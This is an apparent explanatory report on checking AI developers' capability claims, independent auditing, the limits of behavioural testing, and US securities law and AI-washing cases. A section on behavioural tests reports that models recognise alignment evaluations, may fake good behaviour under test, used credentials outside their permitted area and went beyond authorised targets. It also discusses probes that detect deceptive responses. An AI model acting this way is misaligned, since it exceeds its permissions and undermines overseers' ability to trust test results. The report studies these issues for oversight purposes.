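In Milgrom's model, a seller with plenty of data reports the most favourable items, and companies seem to do much the same in launch announcements. Mowshowitz found OpenAI's charts for GPT-6.2 "somewhat selected". The first chart compared GPT-6.2's costs with those of Fable 5.2 at the most expensive setting, and some others showed only OpenAI models. Readers could click through to the rest of the results, so OpenAI emphasised some results but did not conceal the others.

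Readers can also draw too much from an accurate score. In August 2026, while OpenAI was still testing Astra internally, Elon Musk took it as evidence that the Singularity, a point at which AI progress runs beyond human control, had arrived. Marcus, in *OpenAI's amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, accused people who made such arguments of the fallacy of composition, assuming that what is true of a part is true of the whole. ARC Prize called GPT-6 Astra a major advance but noted that its own games, unlike most of the world, have fixed rules and definite goals, and said it was not claiming the model was artificial general intelligence.

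### Which claims are cheap to check

An outsider can easily check some capability claims from the result alone. Finding the two prime numbers whose product is 8,051 takes some work, but confirming that 83 × 97 gives the right answer takes seconds. RSA encryption relies on the same asymmetry with numbers hundreds of digits long. In September 2026, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor an 896-bit RSA challenge number, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Anyone with a laptop can multiply the published factors to confirm that they are correct, without having to trust Anthropic.

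The origin of the seeds behind US elliptic-curve cryptography standards is nearly as easy to check. The National Security Agency supplied these numbers without explanation, which led some people to suspect a backdoor. In *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), Anthropic announced that an internal Claude model had traced them to an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. Anyone who runs the same generator from the same starting point should get the same seeds. Filippo Valsorda, who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result.

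Machine-checked mathematics needs slightly more human judgment. A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step, but a person must still confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem and that no extra assumption has been added. For a famous theorem, many mathematicians can check both without reading the proof. Claude was used in November 2026 to produce a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Mowshowitz (2026) mentioned the proof that month in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

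Test scores are harder to check, and how much harder depends on what the developer releases. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that all the winning entries in that year's ARC Prize competition are open source and run offline. They include a system from Tufa Labs that won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, and anyone with suitable hardware can run it and examine how it works. Outsiders can also run a commercial model such as GPT-6 Astra, but each of ARC Prize's runs cost between $17,000 and $50,000, and nobody else can repeat them exactly without the hidden games. The developer may also change the model or its filters between tests.

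Claims about unreleased models are even harder to check. Until a model is released, the developer decides which outsiders, such as government bodies, can test it. Other outsiders can use only the methods described in the previous section.

Outsiders may never be able to check a developer's figures about its own operations. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed unaided 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. To verify these figures, an outsider would need the list of tasks, OpenAI's basis for estimating how long a person would take, and its definition of "completed".

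Even then the trend would be hard to interpret, because researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. If they learned over those months which tasks the agents do well, the success rate would rise without any improvement in the agents. If they grew more confident and delegated harder tasks, the rate would understate the improvement. OpenAI also reported a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and only 25% for writing code that serves models to users, so a different mix of tasks could change the average a lot.

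### Was it new, and did the AI do it alone?

A claim can be wrong about who found a result even when the result is correct. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, announced in a post that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing the problems, objected that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, finding existing papers that solved the problems, but it had not produced new mathematics. Weil deleted the post.

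AI has since proved much harder results than those announcements claimed. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, which is that any network that stays connected when any single link is removed has a collection of loops that together use every link exactly twice. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a central question in optimisation, and it passed the Lean proof checker (Sophie Huiberts, *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, 2026). The Erdős episode therefore doesn't show what AI can now do in mathematics, but it is still a good example of a claim that failed on novelty, which proof checkers don't test.

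Outside mathematics, it can be harder to establish how much the AI did than to confirm the result. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists have adapted to edit genes. Other biologists can look for the same sequences in the databases, but only laboratory work can establish what the system does, which was still unknown in early October.

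The dispute was about novelty and independence. Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. As CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Rodríguez Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times, for *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team couldn't read them.

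Complete logs would help, including the instructions people gave, the failed searches, and the point when someone decided this enzyme deserved attention. An outsider could also give the same model the original instructions, without access to any later publications, and see whether it found the system again. Success would be good evidence that the model could do the search with only those instructions as guidance. It wouldn't show whether the people who wrote the instructions already had a good idea of where to look, and Anthropic controls most of the evidence about that.

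### What an independent audit could establish

Financial auditors examine a company's confidential records and publish conclusions that outsiders can use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar system for frontier AI developers. Auditors would verify a developer's safety and security claims, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry standards. The audits would cover a claim that a model can't help someone carry out a cyberattack, but mostly not a claim that it writes better code.

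They argue that publishing more information would not be enough, because some details are rightly confidential and others mean little to non-experts. Auditors would need access to the models' internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff. To protect secrets, a developer could show the most sensitive material to a few auditors on its own premises. The public might get a redacted report, while the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would see the full version. If METR's review of Anthropic had followed this plan, the evidence that Anthropic redacted would have gone to at least some people with a duty to act on it.

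Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly concern the properties of a particular system. Level 1 is the best of current practice, and they recommend it as the starting point for frontier AI generally. At level 2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors see more non-public information, take less on trust, and assess risks across the whole company, including those from models it uses internally but hasn't released.

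Higher audit levels leave fewer assumptions untested, and at level 4 auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so even a good audit today leaves some possibility that the company has misled its auditors about something important.

Auditor independence is hard to secure at every level. A developer that pays its auditor and can choose another next year has some influence over what the auditor writes. The proposal would require auditors to disclose financial ties, standardise their contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient one, and impose a waiting period on people who move between auditing and industry. It also calls for other ways of paying auditors, but these still need to be worked out. Several contributors work for organisations that assess or insure AI companies and might gain from the demand the proposal would create,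 although this doesn't make their diagnosis wrong.

Audits also go out of date. Anthropic could have retuned Fable 5's filters on any day, and customers would then have learned little about the new filters from an audit of the old ones. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and they want the finding to lapse automatically when those conditions change. They would combine periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, with automated monitoring of the running system.

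### What behavioural tests can't show

Most current tests are behavioural, meaning the tester gives the model tasks and observes what it does. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, accept that such tests can show that a model has a capability, such as factoring a large number. But they argue that no behavioural test can rule out a hidden objective or deception, because a model that conceals either one during the test leaves the same record as a model that never had it.

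This follows from Bayes' theorem. In the previous section's example, a test moved the outsider's estimate a long way because models with the capability were 16 times as likely to pass as models without it. If a model with a hidden objective behaves in tests exactly like one without it, the ratio is one, and the outsider's estimate should not change. More tests of the same kind don't help. When a model misbehaves in none of 1,000 tests, a statistician can normally be 95% confident that its true rate of misbehaviour is below about 0.3%. But if the model can recognise a test, that limit applies only to its behaviour in tests.

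A low score can understate a model's ability even when no one is hiding anything. GPT-5.6 Sol looked almost incapable of playing ARC-AGI-3's games until OpenAI let it keep its own reasoning. A tester who had used the first result to rule out a dangerous ability would have been wrong because of the test harness. It is therefore easier to verify that a model can do something than that it can't, which is a problem for regulators because they mostly want assurances that it can't.

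There is good evidence that models often recognise tests, or at least consider the possibility. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), UK AISI reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its makers intend. This doesn't prove that the model behaved better as a result, but it makes good results harder to interpret. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside its permitted area in 3.1% of scenarios in one set of Anthropic's tests, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. The newer model may be much better behaved, or it may be better at noticing when it is being tested, and we can't tell which from the percentages alone.

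OpenAI's launch text for GPT-6 Astra raises the same difficulty. It called Astra the company's "most aligned model" and reported that it never went beyond its authorised target in a new test, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions this evidence partly because Astra may have recognised that it was being tested. The post could not rule out that the model was faking good behaviour, though it did not claim that it was, and the test results can't settle the question.

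Seth and Sankarapu would supplement behavioural tests with evidence from inside the model. One method, the linear probe, looks for a pattern in the model's internal activity that distinguishes one kind of response from another. They cite a study in which probes detected between 95% and 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. That accuracy is excellent for checking a suspicious answer, but less so for screening everything a model writes. If one response in 1,000 were deceptive, 100,000 responses would include 100 deceptive ones. The probe would flag at least 95 of those, along with 999 honest responses, so only about one in 11 flagged responses would be deceptive.

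They concede that research on the inner workings of models is not yet mature enough to verify such claims by itself. A tester also needs the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), a record of its internal activity, and examples for checking the probe. Seth and Sankarapu say that independent testers don't have that access under current rules.

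## What securities law requires of a statement about AI

In a case about a capability claim, a court asks whether the company said something false or misleading, whether a reasonable investor would have cared, and often what the speaker knew at the time. A developer can therefore be badly wrong about its model without breaking the law, but even a literally true statement can be illegal if it misleads investors.

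Two US statutes matter most. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 is the basis for Rule 10b-5, the general ban on fraud in buying and selling securities. The Securities Act of 1933 contains Section 11, a stricter rule for the registration statement that a company files before it sells shares to the public.

### The elements of fraud

Rule 10b-5, published in the government's online eCFR as *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices*, bans schemes to defraud, untrue statements of material fact, and omissions that make a statement misleading, in connection with "the purchase or sale of any security". That includes shares that don't trade on an exchange, so a false claim in a pitch to venture capital funds can be fraud, just as one in an annual report can. The rule covered both Anthropic's private sale of shares in May 2026 and its public offering in November.

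An investor who sues must prove that the defendant made a false or misleading statement about a material fact, in connection with a purchase or sale of securities. The defendant must have acted with scienter, which means an intent to deceive or, in most courts, a high degree of recklessness. The investor must also have relied on the statement and lost money because of it. The SEC can bring a case without proving reliance or loss.

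Scienter is usually the hardest part to prove. Since 1995, an investor's complaint has had to state facts that support a strong inference of scienter. Investors normally can't demand the company's internal documents until a judge rules that the complaint can proceed. For a capability claim, the best evidence of what the company knew is often in its test logs, so investors have to write the complaint without it. Many turn to former employees instead.

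A developer's own warnings can make scienter even harder to prove. In December 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit accusing Tesla and Elon Musk of overstating the company's self-driving technology. Tesla had warned that the technology was highly complex and constantly changing. According to *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (Pao, Waxman and Piroli, 2026), the court thought these warnings undermined the inference that Tesla had missed its deadlines through fraud. AI developers could give much the same warning about almost any forecast, and it would usually be true.

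Reliance is easier to prove for listed shares. In 1988 the US Supreme Court, in *Basic v. Levinson*, allowed courts to presume that investors had relied on the market price, on the theory that the price reflects a company's public statements. The company can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that its statement never affected the price. A private company's shares have no such price, so its investors usually have to prove that they relied on the claim directly. This is easier for a fund that kept the pitch documents than for someone who heard the chief executive on a podcast.

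Only people who bought or sold securities can sue for damages under the rule. In 2022 the federal appeals court in New York added that they must have traded the securities the statement was about. Under that ruling, if an AI company falsely announced a model that did legal research, an investor who sold shares in a legal publisher because of the announcement could not sue the AI company.

### Materiality

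In *TSC v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important, meaning that it would significantly alter the "total mix" of information available. The Court didn't want a lower threshold because it thought companies would protect themselves by publishing everything. SEC chair Paul Atkins cited the same concern in January 2026 when he argued that companies already disclose too much immaterial information (Atkins, *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*).

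In *Basic v. Levinson*, the Supreme Court applied this definition to Rule 10b-5 and to events that might never happen. Basic had publicly denied being in merger talks while they were under way. The Court held that the importance of such talks depends on how likely the merger is and how much it would matter to the company. Evidence of likelihood includes board resolutions and actual negotiations. For a claim about transformative capability, the equivalent might be internal test results and the amount of computing power the company had set aside for the project.

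Suppose a company valued at $1.5 trillion has a 5% chance of building a system that would add $600 billion to its value. The expected gain is $30 billion, or 2% of the company's value. Investors might well want to know about an event that could make the company worth 40% more. But a volatile share price can move 2% in a day for no obvious reason, and the company may have little basis for estimating the chance at 5% rather than 2% or 10%.

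The size of the exaggeration matters too. If the company told investors the chance was 25% when its researchers put it at 5%, anyone who believed the company would expect a gain of $150 billion instead of $30 billion. The difference of $120 billion is 8% of the company's value, and a court would probably consider that material. If the company had said 6%, the difference would be $6 billion, or 0.4%, and the investors would have a much weaker case.

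Courts don't apply a fixed threshold to the product of an event's probability and magnitude. NYU Law's *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* notes that the decision set none, whether $1 million or $10 million, and that jurors may suffer from hindsight bias. A 5% chance that a system will work can seem to have always been zero if the system fails, or seem like something the company should have disclosed if it succeeds.

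### Puffery

Lawyers call praise puffery when it is too vague to prove true or false, and courts assume that reasonable investors ignore it. Polek (2026), in *When AI Puffery Becomes Actionable Securities Fraud*, gives the example of Align Technology, the maker of Invisalign, which called China a "great growth market." An appeals court treated this as ordinary corporate optimism.

The online lender Upstart used AI to decide who should get a loan. When investors sued, a federal court in Ohio dismissed their challenge to the company's description of its AI model as a "fairly magical thing" because nobody could test it. But the court let them challenge the claim that the model had a "significant advantage" over models based on traditional FICO credit scores, as Bloomberg Government's *Overpromising Gen AI's Abilities Creates a Pitfall for Companies* (2025) recounts. "Significant" is also vague,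 but the claim names a competitor, and anyone with the loan data could compare the two types of model.

Technical language can stop a statement from counting as puffery. Investors in General Motors sued over statements about the driverless cars of its subsidiary Cruise. In March 2025 a federal court in Michigan dismissed the claims about phrases such as "fully driverless" but not those about "Level 4 autonomy", a term that the Society of Automotive Engineers defines. The judge found it hard to decide so early in the case whether the cars met the engineers' criteria. Pao and colleagues, who work for a law firm that advises companies, note that the two phrases meant much the same thing. They expect companies to respond by describing their AI less precisely.

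A precise claim is more useful to investors because they can check it, but it also gives a plaintiff something to prove false. A developer that wants to avoid lawsuits therefore has a reason to make vague claims instead of publishing numbers, which would be bad for investors. Investors may also take vague claims more seriously than courts assume. Polek thinks courts should ask whether a rational investor would use the statement to revise a valuation of the company. That seems better than judging a statement by its tone, although Polek is an economic consultant and the test would create more work for her profession.

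### Opinions

A company can still be liable for a false statement that begins with "we believe". In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about a pharmacy company that had said it believed its contracts were legal, the Supreme Court held that an opinion isn't an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. Under that ruling, though, investors can sue if the speaker didn't hold the opinion or supported it with a false fact (Lowenthal, Silverman and Gerber, 2015, *Supreme Court Clarifies the Scope of Liability for Statements of Opinion*). "We believe our model is the best at finding software flaws because it found 900 of them last month" includes a factual claim, so the company could be liable if the true number was 90.

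An opinion can also mislead because of what it implies about the speaker's reasons. If a developer writes "we believe our model can't help anyone build a biological weapon", a reasonable investor would assume that the developer has done serious testing. The sentence could mislead if the developer has run no tests, or if its own testers concluded the opposite. It isn't misleading merely because one researcher disagreed, since investors don't expect every fact to support an opinion.

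*Omnicare* was a Section 11 case, but several appeals courts have applied its reasoning to Rule 10b-5. Wording a statement as an opinion can be a strong defence. In August 2025 a federal court in California dismissed a suit against GitLab, which sells tools for software developers, partly because the company had described its AI with phrases such as "we believe" and "we feel". The investors had statements from three former employees, but none identified a feature that performed worse than GitLab had said.

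### Half-truths and silence

Rule 10b-5 comes close to Grossman's model, in which a seller may stay silent but not lie. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the rule's ban on misleading statements covers half-truths but not pure omissions.

Macquarie owned terminals that stored a fuel oil containing about 3% sulphur. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a 0.5% sulphur limit for shipping fuel, but Macquarie didn't discuss the limit in its public offering documents. Its share price fell 41% in 2018 after it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for this oil had declined. Investors argued that SEC rules had required the company to disclose the problem. The Court held that a breach of such a duty isn't enough for a private suit under this part of the rule. Investors must also identify a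 company statement that the omission made misleading.

Suppose a listed developer's new model fails an important safety test. If the company says nothing about the model's safety, investors may have no claim under this part of the rule, even if the failure is material. If the company says the model "passed nine safety tests" and leaves out the tenth, they have a much better case because the statement suggests that the model failed none. The SEC can still punish a company for leaving out information that SEC rules require. The Court also left open whether the rule's ban on fraudulent schemes could cover pure silence.

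### The safe harbour for forecasts

Congress worried that companies would stop making forecasts if investors could sue whenever one went wrong, so in 1995 it created a safe harbour. This is a set of conditions under which a forward-looking statement can't lead to liability in a private suit. The US Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements* covers suits under the 1933 Act, and a nearly identical section covers suits under the 1934 Act, including those under Rule 10b-5.

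A forward-looking statement is protected if the company labels it as such and adds "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could make the result differ. It is also protected if it is immaterial, or if the investor can't prove that the speaker actually knew it was false; proving recklessness is not enough. Since a statement needs to meet only one of these conditions, several appeals courts have held that meaningful warnings protect a forecast even if the speaker didn't believe it.

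The definition of a forward-looking statement includes financial projections, management's plans for the company's products, and the assumptions behind them. "We plan to release a model next year that can run a laboratory" probably qualifies. An industry-wide prediction, such as Amodei's that AI would soon write 90% of code, is less likely to qualify because it isn't clearly a plan or a financial projection. A claim about what a model can do today doesn't qualify, even if the same sentence contains a forecast.

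The safe harbour applies only to a company that already has to file periodic reports with the SEC when it makes the statement, which excludes private companies such as OpenAI. It also excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering. Anthropic therefore had no statutory protection for the forecasts it used to sell its shares in November 2026, although later forecasts could qualify.

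The usual justification is that investors in a new listing can't compare the company's past forecasts with its results, and the company has an unusually strong reason to be optimistic. The law lets the SEC extend the protection to new listings by rule. Dunshee (2026), a lawyer, reviewed the SEC's recent rule changes and proposals in June 2026 and listed none that would do so.

Companies outside the safe harbour can still use an older defence developed by the courts, the "bespeaks caution" doctrine. If a company surrounds a forecast with specific warnings, a court may decide that no reasonable investor could have been misled. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) notes that both public and private companies can use this defence, but that the speaker generally must not have intended to deceive. SEC Rule 175, which dates from 1979, also protects forecasts in a registration statement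 if the company made them in good faith and had a reasonable basis for them.

A warning should give investors a specific reason why the product might fail. For a legal product, one such warning would be "our last two models invented legal citations in 4% of documents." Investors learn almost nothing from "AI is unpredictable." A company also can't describe a problem as a possibility when it has already happened. If its model has escaped from a test environment, a warning that models "could" escape may itself be misleading.

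The defence is one reason prospectuses contain such long lists of risks. Atkins has called risk factors "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers", according to Mondaq's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform*. When a risk appears on the list, a reader can't assume that the company considers it likely or has thought much about it.

### Section 11 and the registration statement

A company is in a much weaker position if the false claim is in its registration statement. Under Section 11, reproduced in the US Code's *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*, investors don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them or, usually, that they read the document. They need to show that it misstated a material fact, or left out one that the law required or that was needed to keep other statements from being misleading. An honest mistake like the one Anthropic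 corrected in its June system card isn't fraud, but a company could be liable for a more important one in its registration statement, however careful it had been.

Investors can also sue the directors, everyone who signed the document, and the underwriters (the banks that sell the shares). Unlike the company, these defendants have a due-diligence defence. They are not liable if, after a reasonable investigation, they believed the statement and had reasonable grounds to believe it. The standard of reasonableness is the care that a "prudent man" would take with his own property.

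Few banks can test a frontier model themselves, and courts have not settled what a reasonable investigation of one involves. A bank would be taking a risk if it quoted a benchmark score without asking about the harness or the number of attempts. It could instead ask for the logs, interview the people who ran the test, and pay an outside evaluator to rerun part of it. The bank has a stronger reason to ask awkward questions than most readers of a launch announcement do, because it may have to defend its investigation in court.

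Underwriting banks have less to prove when a claim comes from an expert or an official document. If an expert has agreed to be named in the registration statement as the author of a report, the banks need only show that they did not disbelieve the report and had no reasonable ground to. The expert then becomes liable for that part. An independent evaluator might count as an expert, which would give investors someone else to sue but might also make evaluators reluctant to be named. The banks' burden is similarly light for a statement taken from an official public document, so a published CAISI report could be valuable to them.

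Damages depend on the offering price. Suppose an investor buys a share in the offering for $100 and sells it for $60 after the company admits that a capability claim was false. She can claim up to $40, but if the company proves that $25 of the fall came from a general decline in technology shares, she gets $15. Another investor who paid $130 on the stock exchange and also sold at $60 has lost $70, but she too can claim no more than $40 because the law ignores anything paid above the offering price.

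Section 11 also limits when investors can sue and which investors can do so. They must sue within one year of when they discovered the falsehood or should have discovered it, and within three years of the offering. The three-year limit is a problem for claims about systems that a company expects to build in five or ten years. Investors must also show that their shares came from the offering, which can be impossible once shares that employees and early investors already owned start trading alongside the new ones. In 2023 the Supreme Court confirmed this requirement in a case about a direct listing, in which existing shareholders sell straight to the public. FindKnowDo's *SEC Pursuing IPO Reform Agenda* describes the decision as significantly narrowing investors' ability to sue after such listings.

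Section 11 doesn't apply to private share sales, which have no registration statement. Investors in those sales depend mainly on Rule 10b-5 and state law, so they usually have to prove more than buyers in a public offering do.

### Where AI belongs in the required disclosures

Section 11 covers omissions of facts that a company was required to state, so it matters what the SEC requires. Most of the requirements outside the financial statements are in Regulation S-K, a set of numbered items that applies to registration statements and annual reports. No item is specific to AI. A frontier developer has to work out where a capability belongs, mainly from these four:

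| Item | What it asks for | What an AI developer might have to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| 101, description of business | Products, competition and the development of new products | What its models do for customers, and the state of an unreleased model that the business depends on |
| 103, legal proceedings | Important lawsuits and government actions | A suit over harm that a model caused |
| 105, risk factors | What makes the investment risky | Unreliable models, failed safety tests, dependence on scarce computing power |
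| 303, management's discussion and analysis | Results, and known trends likely to affect them | Customers leaving for a better model, or the rising cost of running its own |

These items cover the business, so a company doesn't have to disclose a capability just because it is remarkable. A model that proved a famous theorem might have no material effect on revenue, while a slightly higher error rate in a customer-service product could have a large effect. A capability that matters mainly to national security may go undisclosed unless it creates a risk for the company.

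The SEC has deliberately avoided a separate rule for AI. In December 2025 Atkins said that the existing rules were meant to cover the material effects of "any new development", including AI, according to Mayme Donohue, a securities lawyer. SEC staff have used those rules to ask companies for more detail about how they developed and validated their AI and how much they depend on other companies' models. With this approach, the rules don't go out of date whenever the technology changes. But because no rule requires developers to report a particular test, two of them can describe similar models so differently that investors can't compare them.

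In January 2026 the SEC began a review of all of Regulation S-K. Its proposals since then have been about subjects other than AI, such as climate disclosure and, in November, executive pay (Law360, *SEC Finally Issues Proposal To Limit Exec Pay Disclosures*). They would mostly reduce what companies have to publish.

### Five sentences a developer might publish

The five sentences below are invented to show how the rules apply, though the last uses a figure that OpenAI published about its research agents.

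| Sentence | Type of statement | Could a court treat it as false? |
|---|---|---|
| "Our model is the most powerful in the world." | Puffery | Probably not |
| "We have built artificial general intelligence." | Technical term with no agreed definition | Possibly, if the company has defined it |
| "We expect AI to do most of our research by 2028." | Forecast and opinion | Only in limited circumstances |
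| "Outside experts tested the model before release." | Fact | Yes, and it could be misleading even if true |
| "It completed 46% of tasks unaided." | Measured fact | Yes |

"Most powerful" could mean the highest score, the largest model or the widest range of skills, so an investor would struggle to prove it false. But if the sentence headed a table of benchmark scores, a court might read it as claiming the highest scores, and the table would then have to support that claim.

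The claim about artificial general intelligence is harder to classify because no engineering standard defines the term. In the General Motors case, the court could look to such a standard for the meaning of "Level 4". If the company had published its own definition of artificial general intelligence, investors could argue that it had promised a system that met that definition. If it had not, the company would probably call the claim puffery, although a judge might hesitate to find that no investor would take such an extraordinary claim seriously.

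The forecast about 2028 doesn't become false if people are still doing most of the research in 2028. Investors would need evidence of what the company knew or believed when it made the statement, such as a message in which the chief executive called the date impossible. Even with that evidence, a listed company that had given good warnings might win. In a public offering, the company would have to rely on the weaker defences and might lose if it had no reasonable basis for the date.

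The sentence about outside experts is false if nobody outside the company tested the model. If experts did test it, found a serious flaw and advised against releasing it, the sentence would be literally true. But most readers would infer that the tests had gone reasonably well, so leaving out the result could make the sentence a half-truth.

The 46% figure is the easiest to prove false if investors can get the records. They could count the tasks, check how many the system completed, and look for cases where a person stepped in. If the true figure was 20%, the company could be liable under Section 11 even if the mistake was honest, while a suit under Rule 10b-5 would also require proof of scienter. If the true figure was 45%, the error probably wouldn't be material.

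OpenAI was more careful in its actual statement, calling the figure an estimate and limiting it to tasks of two to four hours. Shortening this to "46% of tasks" for a sales presentation would remove the details that made it defensible, because an investor could reasonably take "tasks" to include the week-long ones.

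## How false claims about AI have been punished

US authorities have punished false claims about AI mainly under laws older than the technology. Most of the cases involve AI washing, which means making false or exaggerated claims to investors or customers about whether a product uses AI or what its AI does. The defendants have mostly been small companies, and most of the false statements were about products already in use.

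### The first cases

The SEC brought its first AI-washing cases in March 2024, against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Later that year it sued the former chief executive of Kubient, an advertising-technology company. In January 2025 it settled with Presto Automation, which sold a voice assistant to drive-through restaurants. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* describes the first three cases, and the SEC's order describes the fourth.

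| Company | What it claimed | What the SEC found or alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia | Its AI could "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big" | It lacked the AI it advertised | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and sold AI-driven forecasts | The statements were false and misleading | $175,000 penalty |
| Kubient | Its software prevented about 300% more advertising fraud than competing products | The company had analysed no actual data | The former chief executive pleaded guilty to criminal charges and got a year and a day in prison |
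| Presto Automation | Its assistant removed the need for people to take orders | People had to help with the vast majority of orders, and early versions ran on another company's technology | An order to stop breaking the law, with no fine |

Delphia, Global Predictions and Presto settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, so no court decided how much exaggeration the law allows. The SEC did not fine Presto, partly because the company had cooperated and was short of money. That was reasonable, since shareholders would have borne the cost. But companies running out of money have the most reason to exaggerate and are the least likely to be deterred by a fine.

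Kubient's 300% figure is the claim most like the measured results that AI developers publish, and it appeared in the company's initial public offering documents. But the Justice Department called its case against the chief executive an accounting fraud case, so he didn't go to prison for that figure alone.

Some other cases with AI in the headline involve different kinds of lies. In April 2026 prosecutors unsealed an indictment accusing two former executives of iLearningEngines, which sold AI training software, of inventing customers with sham contracts (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026). *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026) describes an SEC suit over a supposed AI platform for trading cryptocurrency that allegedly took $12.5 million from more than 300 people. An investor could have uncovered either scheme without knowing anything about AI, by calling a customer in the first case or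 trying to withdraw money in the second.

### Nate and Albert Saniger

Albert Saniger founded Nate in 2018. The company promised that its shopping app would complete a purchase on any retailer's website after a single tap, and Saniger told investors that AI placed the orders. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), contractors, mostly in the Philippines, entered the orders by hand.

Two venture capital funds each invested $4 million in spring 2020. Saniger had told one of them that the app processed an order in 10 seconds on average. An employee of the other fund made a test purchase, which appeared to work, and then asked how often a person had to step in. Saniger replied that automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, and more than 99% of the time for Nate's target customers and websites. His answer excluded problems such as declined cards and assumed that Nate's users fairly represented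 "the entire world". The SEC alleges that people were completing virtually every order at the time.

In June 2021 a Nate employee confirmed to Saniger in a message that the automation rate was "essentially zero". That month Nate completed a second funding round of about $34 million, and Saniger sold $3 million of his own shares to one of the investors.

The fund learned little from its test purchase because it could see only that the order had gone through, not whether software or a person had completed it. The SEC alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave staff a "VIP" list of investors' email addresses so they could complete those investors' orders quickly. Timing a few dozen orders from an account the company didn't recognize, some in the middle of the night, would have been a better test.

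Nate also had a dashboard showing the automation rate. In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that Saniger restricted access to it and told employees the data was a trade secret. That was a weak excuse, because a single success rate would have taught Nate's competitors almost nothing.

The scheme began to fail in June 2022, when the news site The Information published an article questioning Nate's use of AI. Nate couldn't complete its next funding round and closed in January 2023, and its investors lost nearly all their money. The SEC and the Justice Department brought charges in April 2025, almost three years after the article. The D&O Diary's *Tech Exec Charged with AI Washing Related Securities Fraud* (2025) found the timing interesting because observers were still unsure how the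 new Trump administration would approach such cases.

Prosecutors charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud, each of which carries up to 20 years in prison. The SEC wants him to give up his profits, pay a penalty and stay off the boards of public companies. Part of its case relies on Section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, which lets the SEC punish some false statements that were merely negligent.

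Saniger, who lives in Barcelona, waived extradition, pleaded not guilty and was free on a $250,000 bond. Both cases were still at an early stage in mid-2026, according to Quinn Emanuel, partly because the SEC had to serve him with papers in Spain. In the criminal case, the court set a September deadline for pretrial motions and a status conference for 5 November. Quinn Emanuel considers this the first AI disclosure case to head for trial instead of a settlement. A trial could show how jurors treat a precise figure surrounded by qualifications, which is also how AI developers report many of their results.

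### Shareholders' class actions

In a class action, one or a few investors sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Published counts of AI class actions seem to differ widely. Cornerstone Research, an economic consultancy, counted seven new suits in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 16 in 2025, while a tally after the first three quarters of 2025 stood at 14. Stanford's database of class actions listed 53 by the middle of 2025.

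Most of the difference arises because the Stanford figure is a running total over several years, and the rest depends on what counts as an AI case. In *Trends in AI-Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025*, Shah, Riper and Nasta started from Stanford's list and removed seven suits that made no specific allegation about AI, including one against SoundHound AI. They then added suits from the second half of 2025 and reached a total of 51 for 2020 to 2025. Cornerstone counted 38 for the last three of those years, which leaves 13 for the first three, or about four a year, so the two counts are fairly consistent.

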